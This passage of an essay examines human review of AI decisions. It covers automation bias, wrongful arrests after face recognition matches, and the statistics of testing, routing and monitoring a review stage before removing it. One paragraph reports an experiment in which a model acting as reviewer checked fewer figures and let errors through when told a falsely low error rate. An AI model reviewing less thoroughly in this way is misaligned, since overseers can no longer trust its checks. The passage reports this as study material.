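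*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that help from an automated system made people more accurate, especially when they were hurried. But they tended to follow the system's label when it was wrong and sometimes overruled it when it was right, even though the experimenters had told them how accurate the system really was. The breast screening experiments found a similar bias in radiologists.

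The order of search results can influence people even without scores. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

A colleague's opinion can sway a reviewer, just as the software's result can. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes earlier experiments in which people compared faces alongside invented verdicts. The verdicts swayed them whether attributed to an algorithm or to another person, even though the researchers had asked participants in the algorithm version to disregard the verdicts.

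Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify the match "separately", which seems to rule out a second person who merely countersigns the first's decision. But the paragraph doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first's decision, or whether either may see the software's score. An organisation could keep the checks more independent by hiding the first decision and the score, and by mixing in photographs of people the software did not select. Both people would still be comparing against the same photograph of the suspect, so a poor one could mislead them both.

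### Wrongful arrests after a false match

The harm from an escaped error can be severe. In January 2025, the Washington Post published an investigation of eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition searches. Fortune (2025) summarises what police had failed to do:

| Failure | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|
| Did not check an alibi | 6 |
| Did not collect key evidence | 5 |
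| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
| Ignored contradictory evidence | 2 |

Some officers had treated the software's suggestions as facts, and one report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

By June 2026, at least 15 people were known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on an incorrect face recognition result, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The true number may be much higher. An earlier Post investigation, described by Biometric Update, drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Defendants who don't know about the search can't challenge it, and their cases aren't counted.

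Fifteen cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests, and the list leaves out false matches that police caught in time. The cases do show how much harm one error can do. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. According to her lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had never been to the state and lost her home, car and belongings while in custody. The AI Incident Database lists a Missouri man, Christopher Gatlin, who reportedly spent more than 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

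### A second look compared with separate evidence

Robert Dillon's case shows why a second verifier might not have helped. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to get a young girl to leave with him. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that an officer photographed the security footage with his phone instead of copying it. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A search using these photographs identified Dillon with a stated confidence of 93%, and deputies arrested him the following August at his home about 300 miles away.

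A second officer comparing Dillon's face with those photographs might well have agreed with the first in good faith, because Dillon may really have looked like the blurred man. Both checks would then have failed for the same reason, the poor photograph.

Other evidence did not have this weakness. The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, which made Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, an unlikely match. The suspect was collecting an order placed in advance, so the restaurant's ordering and payment records might have identified him. The lawsuit says police never asked for them. It also says that licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges after Dillon's lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work that day.

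None of these checks depends on what Dillon looks like, so a strong resemblance would not make them more likely to fail. They can fail in other ways, since an innocent person may have been home alone and a culprit may have a friend who lies for them. But when two verifiers have both accepted a lookalike, checking an alibi is much more likely to expose the mistake than looking at the photograph a third time.

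A line-up, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from several photographs, does not always provide separate evidence. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* sets out the argument in Dillon's lawsuit. Police place the software's candidate among "fillers", photographs of other people who roughly resemble the culprit. But the software has searched a huge database for the closest face, so the candidate will probably look more like the culprit than any filler. A witness who picks the best likeness is repeating the software's choice. The ACLU of Georgia, part of the civil liberties organisation that represents Dillon, says line-ups tainted in this way have led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

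Some American police rules already require separate evidence. According to Lipps's lawsuit, policies in North Dakota and in West Fargo, whose police held the software licence, forbid officers to rely on face recognition alone. The lawsuit alleges that the Fargo detective relied on it alone anyway.

The same dispute is before a federal court in Kentucky. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Florence police arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that department policy treated a match only as a lead. In November 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that,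 at this stage, the detective did not have qualified immunity, a protection from personal liability. The judge did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges, but the ruling gives other officers a reason to look for corroboration.

### The case for a fixed number of people

A legal minimum makes most sense where the organisation that pays for a check doesn't suffer the harm of skipping it. In the invented example, the second person would examine the 50 matches that the first confirmed. At 50 dollars each, that costs 2,500 dollars and stops eight false matches, or about 313 dollars per false match. Even if only a few of those false matches would have led to an arrest, the cost is small compared with what Lipps says she lost. But a police force that counted only its own costs might see 2,500 dollars of spending and very little saving. Lawsuits can make the force pay for some of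 the harm, but only after it has happened and if the victim finds out about the search.

A requirement for two people is also easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether two qualified people recorded a decision, but deciding whether evidence corroborates a match takes judgement. A tainted line-up could satisfy a loosely written rule about corroboration. A fixed minimum also stops an organisation from dropping the second verifier just because that person has rarely objected.

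However, an organisation can have two people confirm each match without getting the benefit. If the second verifier sees the software's score and a colleague's approval, and has thirty seconds to decide, all eight false matches in the example may get through. The 2,500 dollars would then have been better spent on checking alibis. Two signatures could even do harm if they made an investigator more confident and less likely to look for other evidence.

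Requiring a fixed number of reviewers also treats every use alike. A second check may be well worth the delay before an arrest, but less so when police are looking for a missing child and a false match would lead only to a brief conversation. Such urgent searches are a reasonable argument for some exception, but they don't justify exempting a police force that takes months to make an arrest. In Dillon's case, police had ample time to get a second verifier and call his employer.

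## How to test a stage before removing it

The AI Act sets how many people must confirm a face recognition match, but most organisations can remove a review stage whenever they like. To decide sensibly whether to remove one, they need to know how many errors only that stage catches and how much harm those errors would do. They can learn most of this while the stage is still running.

The first step is to list the kinds of error that matter and estimate roughly how much harm each does. An office that pays welfare benefits might separate small miscalculations from payments to the wrong person, and both from refusals that leave a family without money for food. It should write the list before it sees any results, because a manager who wants to save money can easily call an error trivial once the review stage has caught it.

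### Running the stages side by side

In a *shadow run*, each stage records its verdict on the same items without acting on it or seeing the other stages' verdicts. Once all the verdicts are in, the organisation can still stop any item that a stage flagged, so the run need not let through more errors than usual. It's better not to tell reviewers about the run, since they may not try very hard if they think their verdicts have no effect.

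For the two stages in the worked example, with 200 errors among 10,000 items, a shadow run would give these results:

| Verdicts | Items | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages flag the item | 134 | 114 |
| Only A flags it | 226 | 46 |
| Only B flags it | 86 | 6 |
| Neither flags it | 9,554 | 34 |

To count B's unique catches, someone only has to examine the 86 items that B flagged and A passed. Six of these contain errors, which the organisation can then sort by kind and severity. This takes a few days' work at most and is enough to estimate what B adds.

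Comparing the two stages' decisions doesn't show how many errors both miss. A team that examines all 312 items on which the stages disagree will find 52 errors, but it won't find the 34 that both stages passed, because nothing in the records distinguishes them from the 9,520 sound items that both also passed. If the team relies only on disagreements and confirmed flags, it will count 166 errors and conclude that the two stages together catch everything.

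The only way to find the other 34 is to examine items that nobody flagged. A random sample of 500 would contain about two errors on average, with a one-in-six chance of containing none. Even if the sample had no errors, the 9,554 items could still contain as many as 57.

If B's reviewers normally see A's marks, as the radiologists in MASAI saw the software's, they may catch more or fewer errors than they did in the blind shadow run. An organisation that plans to keep showing them the marks should also test B with the marks visible.

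### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Software engineers have tried to avoid the audit by borrowing *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and catches a second batch. If half the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half the fish in the lake. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes how Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections, with two reviewers in place of the two catches.

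The method needs the number of errors that each stage found alone and the number that both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains. The simplest version is:

> estimated total errors = errors A caught × errors B caught / errors both caught

For the worked example, this gives 160 × 120 / 114, or about 168 errors. The two stages found 166 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only two, when they missed 34.

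The formula goes wrong because it assumes the stages are independent. B caught 114 of the 160 errors that A caught, or 71%, so the formula uses 71% as B's catch rate for all errors. But B's true catch rate was 60%, and it did better on those 160 partly because they were easier to catch. If the stages had been independent, they would have caught 96 of the same errors, and the formula would have given exactly 200. If the stages tend to catch different errors, the estimate is too high instead, and if they have no catches in common, the formula divides by zero.

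More elaborate versions allow for differences between errors and between reviewers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types by which of these differences they allow. They can't be used to compare two stages, though, because there are only three counts and four unknowns: the total number of errors, the two catch rates and the overlap. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. With only two stages, and the same errors probably hard for both to catch, it's safer to treat 168 as a lower limit and do the audit.

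### Seeded errors, late discoveries and audits

Somebody also has to know which items really contain errors, and every way of finding out has its own bias.

Seeded errors are useful because the organisation plants them in the work and so knows in advance what the stage should find. They test the stage only on the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The organisation must also make sure it can remove them all.

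Reviewers can miss a much larger share of planted errors when those errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers rose from about 0.3% to just 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%.

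A test with equal numbers of errors and sound items would therefore have put the radiologists' catch rate at 88%, when it was 70% in their daily work. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in practice were visible enough for all six laboratory readers to find. The two settings also differed in ways Evans and colleagues couldn't control, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But seeded errors used to judge a human stage should be rare and spread over a long period.

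Natural errors that come to light later are real, but a record of them, like a record of reverted code changes, leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out the errors B stopped, because those never take effect.

An expert audit of a random sample can find errors that every stage missed. The expert should also see some items that the stages flagged, without knowing which, or the audit will cover only work that everyone has already approved. Experts also make mistakes, and one who trained with the reviewers may miss the same errors they do. It's sensible to use all three sources and check where their results differ. If a stage catches nearly every seeded error of some kind, but audits keep finding real errors of that kind, the seeded ones were probably too easy.

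### What six unique catches can prove

Six unique catches among 200 errors is 3%, but another 200 errors might easily have produced three or ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The cost of an escaped error at which a stage pays for itself is:

> break-even cost = cost per item / (error rate × share of errors that only this stage catches)

B costs 0.80 dollars per item, and 2% of items contain errors. The break-even cost is therefore:

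| B's unique catches | Break-even cost of an escaped error |
|---|---|
| 1.4% of errors | $2,857 |
| 3% of errors | $1,333 |
| 6.4% of errors | $625 |

If an escaped error costs 500 dollars, B loses money anywhere in this range, so a small sample is enough. If an error costs 1,000 dollars, the sample can't show whether B loses money. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point either side of 3% would take roughly 1,100 errors, which means running 56,000 items through both stages.

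A review stage may catch errors that other stages miss even if a sample shows no such catches. If B catches nothing that A missed among 100 errors, its true share of unique catches could still be about 3%, as in the worked example. In general, if something never occurs in a sample, its highest plausible rate is about three divided by the number of cases.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this rule to a person who wants to stop checking an AI's drafts. In its example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with one that escapes takes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile if at least about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To be 95% confident that the defect rate is lower than that, the person would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no defects.

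### Choosing a margin

The organisation should decide how many extra escaped errors it will accept before it looks at the results. The savings set an upper limit:

> largest acceptable increase = money saved / cost of an escaped error

Dropping B saves 8,000 dollars per 10,000 items. At 500 dollars an error, this saving covers at most 16 more escaped errors. The organisation should remove B only if the upper end of the confidence interval for additional escaped errors is below 16, and it may want a lower limit to keep some of the savings. The shadow run passes, because its upper end is 6.4% of 200 errors, or about 13.

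Allowing 16 errors on top of the 34 that already escape is an increase of 47%. This margin is much looser than MASAI's 20% because the harms and costs are different.

The calculation goes badly wrong if the organisation that saves the money doesn't bear all the losses. Suppose it pays only 100 dollars of the cost of each error and its customers pay the other 400. Counting only its own costs, it could justify 80 extra errors, which would do 40,000 dollars of damage to save 8,000. It should at least count the full cost. But it would still be deciding what other people's losses are worth, which is hard to defend when the loss is a missed cancer or a night in jail. In such cases, a regulator or a body that includes the people at risk should set the margin.

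Lijo reports a break-even repair time for defects instead of estimating the actual one. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects in every hundred tasks, it is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. If an organisation published this figure for a stage it wanted to remove, the people affected could object that their losses are larger.

### Withdrawing the stage from a random share of the work

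A shadow run can't show how people will behave once the stage is gone. The next step is to remove the stage from a random share of the work, keep it for the rest, and compare the finished products. Lijo recommends that, after the work is complete, an independent auditor review both groups without knowing which is which.

This kind of trial needs far more items than a shadow run. If the true increase is six per 10,000 and the organisation wants an 80% chance of showing that it is below 16 per 10,000, it would need about 58,000 items in each group and a way to find every escaped error in them. A shadow run of 10,000 items would give about the same chance, because it counts B's unique catches directly. In the trial, they appear only as a small difference between two totals that also vary by chance.

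Few organisations can audit 116,000 items, but they can run a smaller trial to check whether the remaining reviewers change their habits. They can plant the same errors in both groups and compare A's catch rate. They should randomise by team or by week, and reviewers should know when they are working without B. If B is removed from individual items without warning, A's reviewers have no reason to work differently, and the trial will miss the effect.

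### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a company handles a million items a year and would save 800,000 dollars a year by dropping a stage. Once in ten million items, the stage stops an error that would cost five million dollars. Dropping it would therefore lose an average of 500,000 dollars a year, so by the formula the company should remove it. But if the company has only two million dollars, one such error would bankrupt it and end the savings, and the chance of that would be about one in ten every year.

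For losses that nobody can reverse or repay, the organisation needs to limit the probability as well as the average loss, such as by accepting no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance each year. No test could show that a process without the stage meets that limit, because at a million items a year the test would need about three billion items without such a loss. The practical choices are to keep the stage for work that could cause such a loss, or to make the loss reversible with backups, delays or spending limits.

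Tests on ordinary errors are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. The mix of honest mistakes changes little from month to month, and B catches 15% of those that A misses. But an attacker who finds a kind of fraud that A never notices can send only that kind. If B would catch it, B's unique catches rise from 3% of errors to nearly all of them, a change that the shadow run did not reveal. The organisation should hire people to attack the process with and without B, let them adapt to what they learn, and count how often they succeed.

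### When errors become rare

A count of unique catches goes out of date as the AI improves, because fewer errors reach the reviewer and people usually catch a smaller share of rare errors than of common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when half did.

Having more people look doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses. But in one experiment where only 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and the pooled verdict missed even more because majority voting is weak on hard errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which researchers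 tried seven ways to reduce such misses, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on the answers, and it also raised false alarms.

Apart from boredom, reviewers also become less careful because checking a very good model is seldom worth the effort. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become infrequent. A company may then rationally rely on the AI alone and accept its failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that fits this account. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse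 one stayed more critical.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of the result. Suppose a company pays a bonus for every correct item. If the AI's error rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, careful checking can change the outcome of only one item in a hundred instead of one in ten, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. More complicated schemes slow this growth, but the cost of any scheme based only on accuracy still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

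Their remedy is to plant "sentinel" tasks, in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong, and to pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The reward for effort then depends on how many sentinels the company plants, regardless of how good the AI is. The proof assumes that reviewers calculate their own advantage, so it shows how sentinels affect motivation, but they may not cure the tendency to overlook rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

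Model reviewers can also become less thorough. Lijo had a model check AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

These effects multiply. If the error rate in the worked example fell from 2% to 0.2%, and the share of errors that only B catches fell from 3% to 2%, the break-even cost of an escaped error would rise from $1,333 to $20,000. That may be a good reason to remove B, but B may also be catching little because nobody has given its reviewers a reason to look. A trial with seeded errors and a bonus for catching them would be a cheap way to find out.

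### Sending only some items to a person

An organisation can also keep a review stage for only the riskiest items. Suppose a risk score could pick out 2,000 of the 10,000 items that include five of B's six unique catches. Having B review only those items would cost 1,600 dollars and save 2,500, a net gain of 900 dollars. Having B review everything loses 5,000 dollars, and removing B would give up the 900-dollar gain.

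Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of routing on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, statements rated 80% likely were true about 80% of the time.

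In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's figure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the figure rated it as certainly true than when it favored neither true nor false. They would have been right more often if they had followed the AI's confident predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute their failure to do so mainly to overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. When the figure favored neither answer, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI.

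The researchers used these results to predict how well other arrangements would work, then tested five of them on new participants. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured outcomes.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
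| AI when confident, otherwise people without its figure | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its figure | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw. The fifth arrangement, which reduced the AI's figure to three levels, did about as well as showing the figure in full. The preferred policy lets the AI decide when it puts the probability below 33% or above 69%, and sends the other statements to people along with its figure. Showing the figure added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so almost all of the benefit came from choosing which statements people should check.

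*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that routing by confidence beat AI alone and people alone at checking facts. It differs on what to show reviewers, finding that search results and snippets of evidence worked best, while the AI's verdict and confidence made people rely on the AI too much.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people saw Sol's figure and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

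The results don't transfer directly to every review stage. Participants had the final say, so they could replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only stop an item can't do that, though they can still raise false alarms. The experiment also counted every mistake equally. In most organisations, an item with a 5% chance of a 10,000-dollar error deserves a person's attention more than one with a 40% chance of a 100-dollar error, so routing should depend on the possible loss as well as the AI's confidence.

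Confident mistakes are the main danger of routing. Even if the AI's confidence figures are accurate on average, one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong, and no person reviews those answers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar problem in SNAP, the American programme that helps people buy food. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 met it if ordinary review continued as well. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. A gap remained because the AI could not detect some kinds of error, which ordinary review could find in unflagged cases.

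### After the stage has gone

Once B is removed, the organisation no longer has a record of what B would have caught. If few errors are found in the following months, it can't tell whether B was useless or the errors are still hidden. It should therefore keep B on a random 5% of items, including those that the routing rule would skip. In the worked example, this costs 400 dollars per 10,000 items processed. At the present rate, B would make a unique catch in this sample only about once per 33,000 items processed, so the sample won't measure small changes. But if a new kind of error that only B could spot appeared in one item in a hundred, the sample would reveal about five such errors per 10,000 items processed.

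The organisation should also continue the random audits and keep seeding errors for the remaining stages. It can count complaints and repairs, much as the Claude Code team counts reverts.

Average speed can be misleading after a stage is removed. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory to show that the average time per task can fall while the wait gets longer, because a few escaped errors come back as large repairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an item arrives every two hours on average and takes one person exactly an hour, most of it checking. The average wait is 30 minutes. The team cuts the checking, so each item takes 12 minutes, but one in 20 needs eight hours of repairs later. The average work per item falls from 60 minutes to 36, yet the average wait rises to 73 minutes. In their model, overloaded reviewers also let more doubtful work through unchecked.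 The team should therefore watch its longest jobs and its queue, and include repairs in the time it counts.

The organisation should decide in advance what audit result will lead it to restore the stage, and write that down. Suppose it expects 40 escaped errors per 10,000 items without B, audits 1,000 finished items a month and restores B if an audit finds nine or more errors. If the error rate is as expected, an audit will still find that many by chance about once in four years. If the rate doubles, each audit has only about a 41% chance of finding nine or more, so the organisation should expect to take two or three months to restore B. A larger monthly audit would detect the increase sooner.

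A single escaped error of the most serious kind should be enough to restore the stage until somebody has worked out why it escaped. A new model version, a new type of work or a change in the remaining stages should lead to a new shadow run even if no errors have appeared, because the old count of unique catches no longer describes the process. These steps only work if somebody still knows how to do the checking, which is another reason to keep a few of the original reviewers working on the random 5%.
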